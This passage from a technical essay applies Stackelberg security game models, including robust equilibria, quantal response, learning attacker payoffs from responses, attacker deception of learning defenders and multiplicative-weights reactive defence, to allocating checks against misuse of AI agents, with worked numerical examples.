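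The computation is fast, at least when every guard can protect any single target. The algorithm picks a guaranteed payoff, calculates the least coverage that would secure it, and then tries a higher payoff if there are enough guards or a lower one if there are not. Kiekintveld and colleagues solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time that an exact integer program took for 300.

Kiekintveld and colleagues also tested the common shortcut of treating the average of each uncertain payoff as its true value. They drew the attacker's payoffs from known distributions and computed the ordinary equilibrium from the averages. This did poorly in every class of games they tested, so knowing the average payoffs isn't enough. The interval method matched or nearly matched a method that samples thousands of attacker types. However, they tried eight interval widths and reported the best one for each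 setting, whereas a defender has to choose the width before seeing the results.

### Minimax regret

Worst-case planning can put resources on a target where they do little good. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with one guard and three targets, where the attacker's reward for each target may be anything from 0 to 10.

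| Target | Defender's payoff if guarded | Defender's payoff if unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 |

The worst-case rule always guards target 1, because −7 is the lowest payoff in the table, even though guarding it raises the defender's payoff there by only 1. If the attacker cares only about target 2, the defender gets −6 when it could have had 5 by guarding that target.

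Regret is the defender's extra loss compared with the best commitment it could have made if it had known the attacker's payoffs. Here the regret is 11. The minimax regret strategy minimises the largest possible regret. In the example, it guards the targets with probabilities 0.34, 0.44 and 0.22, and the largest regret falls to 6.2.

The defender's lowest achievable loss is 0.25 against the spammer and 0.75 against the vandal. At any c between 1/4 and 3/4, its regret is (1 − c) − 0.25 against the spammer and 4c − 0.75 against the vandal. Both regrets are 0.45 at c = 0.3, and no other c gives a smaller maximum regret.

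This answer, c = 0.3, is hard to justify. It loses the defender 0.7 to a spammer and 1.2 to a vandal, while c = 1/4 loses 0.75 to either. Choosing c = 0.3 over c = 1/4 therefore loses 0.05 less to a spammer but 0.45 more to a vandal, which is worthwhile only if spammers make up over 90% of attackers, and in that case c = 3/4 is better still. So no prior over the two types would make c = 0.3 the best choice. Minimax regret measures how far the defender falls short of the best possible result against each attacker, and the defender could have done very well against a spammer. A developer answerable for deleted files may care more about losing the files than about that shortfall.

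Regret is more persuasive as a guide to what the defender should find out. Nguyen and colleagues use it to choose which payoffs to ask an expert about, because the expert's time costs money and a more precise number is useless if it doesn't change the commitment. A defender considering c = 0.74 only needs to know whether deletion is worth more than about 35% as much as spam to the attacker.

### Attackers who choose nearly the best target

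In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, Gan and colleagues keep the payoffs fixed but relax the assumption that the attacker responds optimally. The attacker may choose any target whose payoff to it is less than δ below the best available, and the defender plans for whichever of these choices hurts it most. The defender sees a slightly suboptimal response whether it has misjudged a payoff slightly, or the attacker has misread the coverages or made a small mistake. A single δ can therefore cover all three cases, and the defender doesn't need to know which one occurred.

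In the example, the attacker won't choose deletion if spam is worth at least δ more, so the defender sets c = (3 − δ)/4 and loses (1 + δ)/4. If δ = 0.1, then c = 0.725 and the loss is 0.275, and an attacker who values deletion at 1.1 still prefers spam. The loss grows smoothly with δ. Gan and colleagues prove more generally that, under a mild condition on the game, the leader's guaranteed payoff changes at most in proportion to δ when δ is small and approaches the ordinary equilibrium payoff as δ goes to 0.

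The drawback is again computation, because even finding a close approximation is NP-hard for general leader-follower games. The interval algorithm is fast only because it handles a special kind of game.

The method is meant for small errors. A defender who thinks it faces a spammer would need δ = 2, two-thirds of the spammer's largest payoff, to keep a vandal from deleting files.

### Quantal response

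A quantal response attacker chooses better targets more often but sometimes errs. In the usual form, the probability of attacking target j is

exp(λUⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ),

where Uⱼ is the attacker's expected payoff from target j and λ measures how reliably it picks the best one. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. The attacker's behaviour now changes gradually as the payoffs change, so the defender's loss no longer jumps.

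Against such an attacker, setting c slightly below the switching point helps little. With λ = 5, the attacker chooses deletion half the time at c = 0.75 and still 45% of the time at c = 0.74, where the defender's average loss is about 1.48. The best commitment is c ≈ 0.57, at which the attacker chooses deletion less than 3% of the time and the average loss is 0.48. The best c rises to about 0.64 with λ = 10 and falls to about 0.43 with λ = 2.

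The model has been tested on people more than the others have. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013), 547 people played 11,102 rounds of an online game in which they picked a target to rob. The plain formula fitted the players' choices in 8 of 100 test games. A version that replaced expected payoff with a weighted sum of coverage, reward and penalty fitted 51. Coverage had by far the largest weight, which suggests that people avoided guards more than they would have if they were maximizing expected value.

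The main competitor was MATCH, which limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake in proportion to the attacker's own loss from it, without modelling the mistakes themselves. In the example, a one-to-one limit gives c = 4/9 and a loss of 0.56. MATCH had beaten the plain quantal model in earlier experiments, but the version with the weighted sum beat MATCH by a statistically significant margin in 13 of 22 games and lost in one. That version also did better than a strategy built for a perfectly rational attacker when veterans of an Israeli intelligence unit played the attacker.

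But the game showed every player the reward and penalty for each target, so the experiments tested how people act on payoffs that the defender also knows. A defender of an AI system usually doesn't know the attacker's payoffs. Yadav and Nguyen (2015) tried to handle both problems together with the CONQUER algorithm, which minimises the largest regret over uncertain payoffs for an attacker who follows a quantal response model.

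The next table shows the defender's loss under each commitment against three best-responding attackers. In the row for the prior, p is assumed to be below 9/11, and c is set slightly below 1/4 to avoid the tie.

| Method | c | Loss if payoffs are 3 and 1 | Loss if payoffs are 3 and 1.1 | Loss if payoffs are 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, slightly backed off | 0.74 | 0.26 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
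| Near-best responses, δ = 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 2.90 |
| Intervals of ±10% | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 2.84 |
| Quantal response, λ = 5 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 2.28 |
| Minimax regret over both types | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Prior over both types | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Maximin | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Protecting against a small error in the attacker's estimated payoffs reduces the defender's payoff by 0.02 or 0.03. The reduction is about 0.5 when the defender protects against a different kind of attacker, which leaves it little better off than if it had ignored the attacker's payoffs.

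### The honeypot experiments

The decoy study by Rahman and colleagues from August 2026 is the most thorough recent test of quantal response as insurance. In its games, the defender chooses the probability of placing a decoy, or honeypot, at each node of a network, and the attacker picks one node to attack. The smaller of its two networks has five servers and gateways with well-known flaws such as Log4Shell and Heartbleed, and three physical devices such as an industrial controller. The larger has 16 nodes and adds backup copies of the same systems. The payoffs come from public severity scores, and each network is tested with two versions of the scoring system, which makes four games.

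Rahman and colleagues computed the quantal strategy for six assumed values of λ, from 0.5 to 50, and tested each version against attackers whose true λ took the same six values. The quantal strategy beat the strong Stackelberg strategy in all 144 combinations across the four games, even when the assumed λ was far from the true value.

In the 16-node game with the newer scores, both strategies put decoys on the same five nodes with nearly the same probabilities, although the researchers had expected the quantal strategy to win by spreading decoys over more nodes. The strategies differed in how they handled the tie among those five nodes. The quantal strategy allows for attacks on all five and adjusts the probabilities so that the defender does about as well whichever one the attacker picks.

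The size of the benefit is less clear. In that game the gains ran from 0.03 to 0.49 points on a payoff of about −77, which is well under 1%. In the 16-node game with the older scores, the Stackelberg strategy got about −80 in play and the quantal strategy was worth about −65.5, an improvement of roughly 18%. Yet Rahman and colleagues reported gains of 46% to 175% when they varied five parameters of the 16-node game over 25 settings. These gains are hard to reconcile with the 18% figure because they rescaled the payoffs separately for each setting and did not report the payoffs behind the percentages. The quantal strategy did better in all 25 settings, which is stronger evidence for it than the percentages are.

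Another experiment tested the strategy for λ = 2 against 18 attackers, many of whom did not follow the quantal formula. This strategy did better than the Stackelberg strategy against 12 of them, including attackers with a different kind of random error and one who broke ties in the way worst for the defender. The two strategies did almost equally well against two attackers. The λ = 2 strategy did slightly worse, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against the other four, who usually or always picked a single best target.

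Two features of the experiments limit what a developer can conclude from them. First, the Stackelberg strategy was tested exactly at the tie, where it is weakest, and the experiments did not include MATCH or the interval method, which also avoid ties. Second, the defender always had the attacker's payoffs right. The errors tested were about how the attacker chooses, except for the random noise, which resembles small errors in the payoffs. The experiments therefore did not test a large error about what the attacker wants, such as mistaking a vandal for a spammer.

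The choice of λ also needs care. Rahman and colleagues suggest 5 as a default, with lower values for automated scanners and higher ones for targeted attackers, and note that studies of people typically find values between 0.5 and 2. But λ multiplies the payoffs, so its meaning depends on their scale. Rewards and penalties in the online game ran from −10 to 10, while a successful attack on the most valuable server in the honeypot game is worth over 100, so the same λ represents a much more careful attacker in the honeypot game.

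An attacker who sometimes errs can also be worse for the defender than one who never errs, so assuming a flawless attacker is not a cautious choice. In the 8-node game, the defender did worst at λ = 0.5, the second-lowest value in the sweep. In the spam example, the defender's best achievable loss is 0.5 against a random attacker, about 0.79 at λ = 0.5, and close to 0.25 against a nearly perfect attacker.

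### Using attacker types to look for bugs

These methods all divide up protection. *VCAO* (Mishra, 2026) applies attacker types to a task closer to red teaming, which is deciding where to search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A language model directs tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it crashes, and analysers, which trace how data moves through the code.

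The system first maps the kernel as a graph that leads from entry points, through internal functions, to an attacker's goals, such as full control of the machine. An attacker's move is a path through this graph. The model includes three types of attacker (well-resourced persistent groups, opportunists and insiders), each with its own rewards and prior probability. A program derived from DOBSS divides the search budget among the files, assuming that each type will take its best path. After the tools have run, the system updates its estimate of where the flaws are and solves the game again.

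Mishra tested this on 847 known Linux flaws from 2019 to 2025, using older snapshots of the code, and measured the severity of confirmed findings per unit of budget.

| Method | Severity found per unit of budget |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing alone | 0.42 |
| Static analysis alone | 0.59 |
| Several agents, no game | 0.81 |
| VCAO with a bandit rule in place of the game | 0.89 |
| Full VCAO | 1.13 |

The full system found 2.7 times as much as fuzzing alone and 1.4 times as much as the agents without a game. The fourth row best isolates the game's effect. It replaces the Stackelberg calculation with a bandit rule, which favours the options that have worked best so far while making some allowance for those it has tried little. This change cut the yield by 21%. Switching off belief updating cut it by 31%, so learning from the tools' output mattered more than modelling the attacker.

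These results provide little evidence about attacker types. Mishra does not explain where the prior comes from and did not test the system with a different prior or with a single type. The design includes a step that revises the prior after observed attacks, but a replay of old flaws involves no attacks and so could not test that step. One reported benefit, a 68% reduction in the attacker's payoff, was calculated within the same graph that the system used to make its choices. The flaws were also public, so the language model's training data may have included some of them. The paper describes a second test on current kernel code but gives no results for it.

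Mishra argues that assuming a rational attacker is only a mild limitation, because the strong Stackelberg equilibrium tolerates some irrationality. The honeypot experiments and the example above both suggest otherwise.

### Where a prior over AI attackers could come from

A prior over the attacker's payoffs usually comes from experts. The Los Angeles police, for example, could draw on long experience of smugglers. Nguyen and colleagues warn that in counter-terrorism a prior can be nearly as hard to assess as the payoffs themselves. The warning applies at least as strongly to AI agents that read mail and move files, because they have a much shorter history.

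A defender benefits from first working out how precise the prior has to be. In the example, an expert only needs to judge whether spammers make up more than 82% of attackers. If experts' estimates of that share range from 70% to 95%, committing to c = 3/4 has an expected loss between 0.39 and 1.08, even if attackers break ties in the defender's favour. A defender who cannot narrow that range can stay just below c = 1/4 and lose about 0.75 against either type of attacker.

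Published counts of attacks are a second possible source, but they depend heavily on where somebody looked. Google found pranksters, for example, while OpenAI found thieves. The counts also measure attempts, and one person with a script can make thousands. Counts of attempts are fine for predicting the next attempt, but a defender that closes accounts or blocks senders needs to know how many different attackers there are.

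Red teams can show which attacks are feasible and roughly how much work they take, which helps the defender estimate an attacker's costs. But they can't show how common each type of attacker is, because the defender chose the red teams' goals.

The defender's own logs may contain no information about the attackers' types. Suppose the defender has been checking for spam in 20% of sessions. A spammer then gets 2.4 from spam and 0.2 from deletion, and a vandal gets 0.8 from spam and 0.6 from deletion, so both send spam. The log would be full of spam whether the attackers were all spammers or all vandals. The two types behave differently only when the defender checks between 25% and 75% of sessions for spam, and in that range a vandal reveals its type by deleting somebody's files.

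## Learning the attacker's payoffs from its responses

A defender learns little about the attacker's payoffs from attacks logged under the same coverage, but can learn more by varying the coverage and observing how the attacker's choices change. In the standard learning model, each round is called a query: the defender commits to a coverage and sees which target the attacker chooses as its best response. The defender starts with no knowledge of the attacker's payoffs, and each response rules out some possible values.

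### Finding the switching point in seven queries

In the earlier example of the agent that handles mail and files, the defender checks a session for spam with probability c and for deletion with probability 1 − c. A blocked attack is still worth 0 to the attacker, but now the defender doesn't know how much the attacker values a successful spam attack (S) or a successful deletion attack (D). If the attacker responds to c with spam, then S(1 − c) is at least Dc, so S/D is at least c/(1 − c). If it responds with deletion, S/D is at most c/(1 − c).

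Bisection is a simple way to use these responses. The defender queries the middle of the range that could still contain the switching point and keeps the half that fits the response. The table shows the search against an attacker whose true values are 3 and 1 and who breaks ties in the defender's favour.

| Query | c | Response | Range left for the switching point | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
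| 1 | 0.5 | spam | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | spam (tie) | 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | deletion | 0.75 to 0.875 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.813 | deletion | 0.75 to 0.813 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 0.781 | deletion | 0.75 to 0.781 | 3.13 |
| 6 | 0.766 | deletion | 0.75 to 0.766 | 3.06 |
| 7 | 0.758 | deletion | 0.75 to 0.758 | 3.03 |

After seven queries the range is less than 0.01 wide, and S/D must lie between 3 and about 3.13. The defender has not learned S or D separately, since an attacker with S = 300 and D = 100 would respond the same way. But the defender needs only the ratio to choose c.

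The defender loses 16.7 over the seven attacks of the search, compared with 5.6 if it had stayed at the maximin strategy of c = 0.2, because five of the queries drove the attacker to deletion. Settling at c = 0.74 afterwards saves 0.54 per attack relative to maximin, so the defender breaks even after about 21 more attacks. A defender who expects fewer than that should stop early. The first response shows that spam is worth at least as much as deletion to the attacker, so the defender could stay at c = 0.5 and lose 0.5 per attack. This captures more than half of the possible improvement on maximin's loss of 0.8, with no files deleted.

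### Searching among many attack families

With one check per session and three families, the defender's possible commitments form a triangle. At each corner, the defender always checks the same family. Each family is the attacker's best response in one part of the triangle, called its best-response region. The boundaries between regions are straight because the attacker's payoffs change linearly with coverage. Once the defender knows these boundaries, it can compute the equilibrium as before, with one linear program per region.

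Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, trace this approach to Letchford and colleagues (2009). The 2009 algorithm samples commitments at random to discover the regions, then bisects the line between two commitments that produced different responses to find a point on a boundary. More bisections nearby give enough points to determine the rest of the boundary. Random sampling can take a very long time to hit a small region, so in the worst case the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of the leader's actions.

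Security games have very many actions because each full assignment of guards counts as one. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) avoids searching over these assignments by searching over coverages. Its algorithm improves the commitment within the regions it knows, and when the attacker unexpectedly chooses a target outside them, this reveals a new region. With high probability, the algorithm finds a nearly optimal commitment within a number of queries that grows as n^6.5 for n targets, times a factor that depends on the required accuracy and the number of digits in the payoffs.

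For ten targets, n^6.5 is about 3 million. This is an upper bound, and a typical game may need far fewer queries, but every query here is an attack on a user. Blum and colleagues consider learning from real attacks reasonable against smugglers but questionable against terrorists. They also have to assume that no region is extremely small. If the attacker chose the one harmless target only at a single, exact set of coverages, the defender could not find that set with any practical number of queries.

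Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, cut the number of queries to roughly n, from about n³ for an algorithm by Peng and colleagues (2019). They prove that one commitment solves the problem for all the regions at once. This commitment minimises the attacker's best payoff and wastes no coverage on targets the attacker would ignore anyway. Their algorithm, Clinch, queries the centre of the set of commitments not yet ruled out. If the attacker chooses target i, the optimum must give i at least as much coverage as the query did, so Clinch discards every commitment that gives i less. With two families, this amounts to bisection.

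The shortcut relies on the simple structure of security games, in which more coverage of one target has no effect on the payoffs from the others. Retraining can break that condition, and the defender then faces a general leader-follower game. There, according to Bacchiocchi and colleagues, Peng and colleagues proved that the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of either the leader's or the follower's actions. Bacchiocchi and colleagues give an algorithm that needs, apart from logarithmic factors, on the order of

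n² × (m⁷L log(1/ζ) + C(m + n, m))

queries. Here m and n are the numbers of leader's and follower's actions, L is the number of bits in each payoff, ζ is the acceptable probability of failure, and C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from m + n. That last term is 184,756 when both players have 10 actions and about 138 billion when both have 20.

Their paper also shows where the algorithm of Peng and colleagues fails. The algorithm needs the attacker to break ties in whatever way helps the search, and the second query in the table above landed exactly on a tie. Even when all its assumptions hold, in one game it bisects a line that lies entirely within one region, so the search ends at the edge of the space of commitments, where the next step is impossible. In another game, a boundary passes so close to a randomly drawn starting point that bisection takes exponentially many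 steps to find the gap. Bacchiocchi and colleagues avoid these failures by querying just inside a region instead of at its corners, and by limiting the number of digits in a random commitment.

### When the attackers differ

A developer rarely faces the same attacker every time. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader who meets a follower of a randomly drawn type each round and knows neither the types' payoffs nor how common each type is. The paper measures the leader's regret over T rounds against the best single commitment. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average extra loss per round falls towards zero.

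Learning can fail badly when the leader sees only the follower's actions. For any learning algorithm, there is a game with a small fixed number of actions and types in which the regret over about 2^(2L) rounds is at least proportional to 2^(2L), where L is the number of bits in each payoff. With 32-bit payoffs, both the number of rounds and the regret are on the order of 2^64, or 18 billion billion. In the proof, the only good commitments lie in a tiny region that could be in any of about 2^(2L) places. Every commitment outside that region brings the same responses, so the leader has to try the places one at a time.

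When the leader also learns the follower's type after each round, and the number of leader actions is fixed, Bollini and colleagues achieve regret that grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of rounds. Playing a hundred times as many rounds therefore cuts the average extra loss per round by about a factor of ten. Their algorithm estimates how common each type is, sets aside types too rare to matter, maps the regions of the remaining types, and discards commitments that are clearly worse. It then repeats these steps with half the tolerance.

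The negative result applies to the worst possible game, and the spam example is much easier. Suppose 70% of attackers are spammers and 30% are vandals. At c = 0.5 only the vandals delete files, so the defender can estimate the share of vandals from the share of deletions over many attacks, even if the attacks are anonymous.

Bisection does not work on this mixture because there is a 30% chance that a vandal answers the first query, and the search then never returns to values above 0.5. The defender could find the spammers' switching point by repeating each query many times and following the majority response. But at that point, c = 3/4, it would lose 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.075 on average, which is worse than maximin. The defender therefore has to use the proportions of the responses as well as the most common one.

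### An attacker who lies

These algorithms assume that each response is the attacker's true best response, or close to it. But an attacker who expects the defender to learn may do better by imitating an attacker with different payoffs. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan et al.) proves that in a security game the attacker always has an optimal lie that leads the defender to play its maximin strategy. If that strategy gives every target some protection but no target full protection, every optimal lie has this effect. One such lie is to pretend that the game is zero-sum.

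The defender's losses in the example are 1 and 4, so the attacker pretends to value spam at 1 and deletion at 4. It sends spam when c is at most 0.2, where 1 − c is at least 4c, and deletes files when c is higher. A defender who believes these responses commits to c = 0.2, and the attacker sends spam. The defender's loss rises from 0.25 to 0.8, while the attacker's true payoff rises from 0.75 to 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The defender could have calculated c = 0.2 from its own losses without making any queries.

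Gan and colleagues leave out the payoff an attacker loses by lying during the search, because they expect the learned commitment to last much longer than the search. This omission is harmless in the example. At the first query, c = 0.5, the liar deletes files for a payoff of 0.5 when spam would have given it 1.5. But this response moves the search towards low values of c, where spam has a high payoff. Over seven queries the liar collects about 8.6, while an honest attacker collects about 6.2.

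*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to leader-follower games in general. A follower that lies consistently about its payoffs can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, and no others. So the lie can take away everything the defender hoped to gain from learning, but it can't leave the defender with less than its maximin payoff once the learning is over.

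Some lies are easy to spot because no fixed payoffs could explain the attacker's behaviour, as when it sends spam at c = 0.1, deletes files at 0.3 and sends spam again at 0.5. But Birmpas and colleagues show that a lying attacker does no worse by giving only responses that some set of payoffs would produce, and that it can compute the best such lie quickly.

An attacker that lies about its payoffs needs to know what the defender stands to lose, but keeping those estimates private only weakly protects a developer. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that the attacker can try different false payoffs, observe the defender's commitment in response to each one, and find the best lie in a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The model assumes that the defender takes each attempt for a new opponent, which is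 plausible where accounts are easy to create, and tailors its defence to each opponent. A developer that runs the same checks for everybody would reveal much less this way.

### Making lies unprofitable

The defender can discourage lies by committing to a policy, which fixes in advance how it will respond to each set of payoffs it might learn. Suppose the defender knows that the attacker is either the spammer or a real zero-sum attacker with payoffs 1 and 4. It announces c = 0.74 for an attacker who behaves like the spammer and c = 0.21 for one who behaves like the zero-sum attacker.

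At c = 0.21, a real zero-sum attacker deletes files, and the defender loses 0.84, slightly more than 0.8. A spammer imitating that attacker must also delete files, which gives it a true payoff of only 0.21. If it responded honestly, it would face c = 0.74 and get a payoff of 0.78. Imitation therefore no longer benefits the spammer, and the defender's loss to it falls from 0.8 to 0.26.

The defender loses so little with this method because there are only two types of attacker. If the defender had to allow for any ratio of payoffs, the spammer could imitate an attacker who switches at c = 0.3, and the defender would need a deterrent for that lie too. It could set c just above every switching point it learns, but an attacker who really switches at 0.5 would then delete files and cause a loss of about 2.

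Gan and colleagues give a fast algorithm for finding the best policy when the attacker's type comes from a finite list. They rate a policy by the ratio of the defender's payoff to what it would get from an honest attacker of the same type, taking the worst ratio over all types. In their randomly generated games, a defender who ignored manipulation usually did almost as well as one with the best policy. The difference became large when they added the zero-sum type to every list, because the other types could then gain by imitating it. An AI developer can hardly leave that type off its list, since it describes a saboteur who wants to do as much damage as possible.

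When the defender can't list the types, Gan and colleagues suggest using the quantal response formula. The defender adjusts its coverage slightly so that the attacker chooses randomly among tied targets, favoring those where the defender loses less. An honest attacker doesn't mind, because the tied targets are worth the same to it, but a liar may end up attacking a target it doesn't want. In the example, this doesn't remove the incentive to lie. At c = 0.2 the defender loses 0.8 from either attack, so each is equally likely, and the liar expects (2.4 + 0.2)/2 = 1.3, which is much less than 2.4 but still more than the 0.75 it would get from honesty.

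Outside security games, good policies are harder to find. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proves that even approximating the best policy is NP-hard in general. A good policy can still help, as in the paper's example of a ranger and a poacher. The poacher has two equally likely types, and one gains by imitating the other. The ranger's payoffs range from −1 to 1, and its average payoff is 0 if it ignores the imitation and about 0.25 with the right policy.

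All these policies work only if a deceptive attacker keeps pretending. A spammer facing c = 0.21 could stop, send spam and collect 2.37 per attack until the defender noticed the change.

Learning more slowly also discourages lies. A liar gives up something now to get a weaker defence later, and later gains are worth less to an attacker whose account may be closed by then. Haghtalab and colleagues represent this with a discount factor γ, so that a payoff one round from now is worth γ times as much as the same payoff today. If the defender waits D rounds before using a response, the most that a lie can bring the attacker is worth γ^D/(1 − γ) today, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. To keep this below a small number ε, the defender needs a delay of

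D = H log(H/ε), where H = 1/(1 − γ),

rounded up to a whole number. H is roughly how many rounds ahead the attacker looks. With ε = 0.1, the delay is 47 rounds for γ = 0.9, 691 rounds for γ = 0.99 and 9,211 rounds for γ = 0.999.

The attacker then responds almost honestly, and Clinch tolerates the small errors that remain. Simple bisection with a delay of 691 rounds would still need about 4,800 attacks for its seven queries. Haghtalab and colleagues use the waiting time more efficiently by batching queries, and their method's regret grows roughly as n(log T + H), apart from logarithmic factors.

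The guarantee holds for a single long-lived attacker who is less patient than the defender. A spammer who expects to lose the account within days may fit that description, but an intelligence service that can wait for years may not. The delay also conflicts with the need to patch quickly, since no developer would leave a known hole open for 691 attacks to deter attackers from disguising their payoffs. A developer could instead patch known holes at once and change the frequency of its checks only at fixed intervals, such as with each release.

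### What usage logs can reveal

The query model assumes that the defender sees every response, but successful attacks on AI systems often leave no trace. If the log records only blocked attacks, it overstates how often attackers use the families that the defender checks most. For example, if attackers make 1,000 spam attempts and 1,000 deletion attempts while c = 0.74, the log will show about 740 spam attempts and 260 deletion attempts.

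The defender can correct for this because it chose the coverage. Dividing 740 by 0.74 and 260 by 0.26 gives 1,000 for each. The correction works only if a check catches every attack of the kind it looks for. If the spam check misses some, the defender also needs its miss rate, which a red team can estimate for the attacks it knows how to make. The defender can't estimate the number of attempts from a family it never checks for, because the log would show zero attacks however many there were.

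Attackers must also notice each change in coverage before they can respond to it, and small changes take thousands of sessions to detect. The last few queries of a bisection change coverage only slightly, so attackers' responses to them would be almost random unless the defender published its coverage frequencies.

Having many attackers in one log makes learning harder, but it also weakens each attacker's incentive to lie. An attacker responsible for 1% of the attacks bears the full loss from its own lie and barely moves the defender's estimate, while every other attacker shares the benefit. Manipulation is a greater danger when one group dominates the log. Such a group may also lose less by lying than the models assume. In the models, an attacker has to give up a real attack to mislead the defender, but in practice it can send thousands of deletion attempts that it expects the defender to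 block and carry on with its spam as before. A defender who counts accounts or campaigns instead of attempts is harder to fool in this way, unless accounts are cheap.

Patches cause a different problem, because all seven queries in the example have to concern the same game, with the same attacker payoffs and the same two families. A patch can change how much work a successful attack takes, and new features change what it is worth. The attack that got around OpenAI's September 2025 patch is some evidence of what attackers turn to when their first choice is gone, but a response like that doesn't narrow the earlier range for S/D. If the developer changes its coverage only once per release and releases monthly, seven queries take seven months, and the first responses may no longer apply by the end.

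One coarse query between two releases is more realistic. A defender playing the maximin strategy could raise c from 0.2 to 0.5, publish the change and count the attacks that follow. At c = 0.5 it checks for both families equally often, so if the two checks are equally reliable, the families appear in the log in their true proportions. If fewer than 20% of the attacks are deletions, the defender loses less at c = 0.5 than it did at 0.2 and can stay there; otherwise it should return to 0.2.

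## Defending from observed attacks without a model of the attacker

The defender can also ignore the attacker's payoffs and shift its protection towards the kinds of attack it has seen. This requires a record of past attacks but no queries to estimate payoffs. Online learning, the study of decisions made round by round without a forecast, provides rules for doing this, with guarantees that hold for every possible sequence of attacks.

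### Regret and multiplicative weights

Suppose the defender can run one check per session to look for three families of attack. The defender loses 1 for each unblocked attack and nothing for each blocked one. Under the multiplicative weights rule, each family starts with a weight of 1, and the defender doubles a family's weight whenever an attacker uses it. A family's share of the checks is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. The table shows successive attacks on families 1, 1 and 2.

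| Round | Weights | Shares of the checks | Family attacked | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 4, 1, 1 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4, 2, 1 | 4/7, 2/7, 1/7 | | |

The defender loses 2 over the three attacks. If it had always checked for family 1, it would have lost 1, which is the least that any fixed choice could have lost. Its regret is therefore 1. Over T rounds with N options,

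regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(pₜ) − minᵢ Σₜ ℓₜ(i),

where pₜ is the division of checks in round t, ℓₜ(pₜ) is the expected loss under that division, and ℓₜ(i) is what the defender would have lost with every check on family i.

If each loss lies between 0 and 1 and the defender chooses the multiplier to suit T, its regret is at most about √(T ln N / 2). For N = 3 families and T = 1,000 attacks, that is about 23, or 0.023 per attack. This bound uses a multiplier of 1 + √(2 ln N / T), or 1.047 in this example. A multiplier of 2 suits a game of about two rounds and overreacts in a longer one. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* that an adversary can force essentially this much regret on the rule, so a better proof could not shrink the bound.

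The bound assumes that after each round the defender can work out how much it would have lost with each option. It can do this if it knows which family the attacker used. If it learns only the result of its own choice, *Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) cites a regret bound about √N times as large, or about ten times as large with 100 families.

The rule also amplifies the bias in a log that records only blocked attacks. If attackers use two families equally often, and the defender checks for the first in 60% of sessions and the second in the other 40%, the first family supplies 60% of the log entries. The rule then raises that family's share of the checks, which skews the next log further. Dividing each family's count by the share of sessions in which the defender checked for it, as before, prevents this.

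### Reactive security

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) uses multiplicative weights to show when fixing whatever attackers have just exploited is an effective defense. Many security experts dismiss this practice as bug-chasing.

The model represents a company's systems as an attack graph. Each point is a state, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step from one state to another. An attack is a path through the graph and earns the attacker the rewards at the points it visits. The defender divides a budget B among the edges. Spending d on an edge raises the attacker's cost of using it by d/w, where w measures how hard the edge is to defend, but no amount of spending closes the edge.

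The defender starts with no knowledge of the graph. Each attack reveals the edges on its path, and the defender increases the weight of each of those edges by a multiplier, which is larger for edges that are easier to defend. It then divides its budget B among the edges in proportion to their weights. An edge that nobody has attacked gets nothing. The multiplier shrinks as attacks accumulate, which keeps the defender from overreacting to the latest one.

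Barth and colleagues compare this rule with every fixed allocation, including the one that a defender with full knowledge of the graph and the rewards would choose. The attacker's average profit per attack under the rule exceeds its average profit under the fixed allocation by at most

B√(ln E / 2T) + B(ln E + v)/T,

where E is the number of edges and v is the average of 1/w. With 20 edges that all have w = 1, the excess is at most 16% of B after 100 attacks and about 4% after 1,000.

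The defender doesn't need to know the rewards because a given path earns the attacker the same reward under either defence. Subtracting one profit from the other cancels the reward and leaves only the attacker's costs, which the defender can calculate from the path and its own spending. Undiscovered flaws do limited harm because an attacker can use a hidden edge for free only once before the defender starts to protect it. The term Bv/T accounts for these free attacks and shrinks as T grows.

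A fixed defence built on a wrong guess can do much worse. Suppose ten servers look equally exposed but only one is worth anything to the attacker. A defender who doesn't know which server that is will spread its budget evenly, so the attacker needs only a tenth of the effort it would need if the whole budget protected that server.

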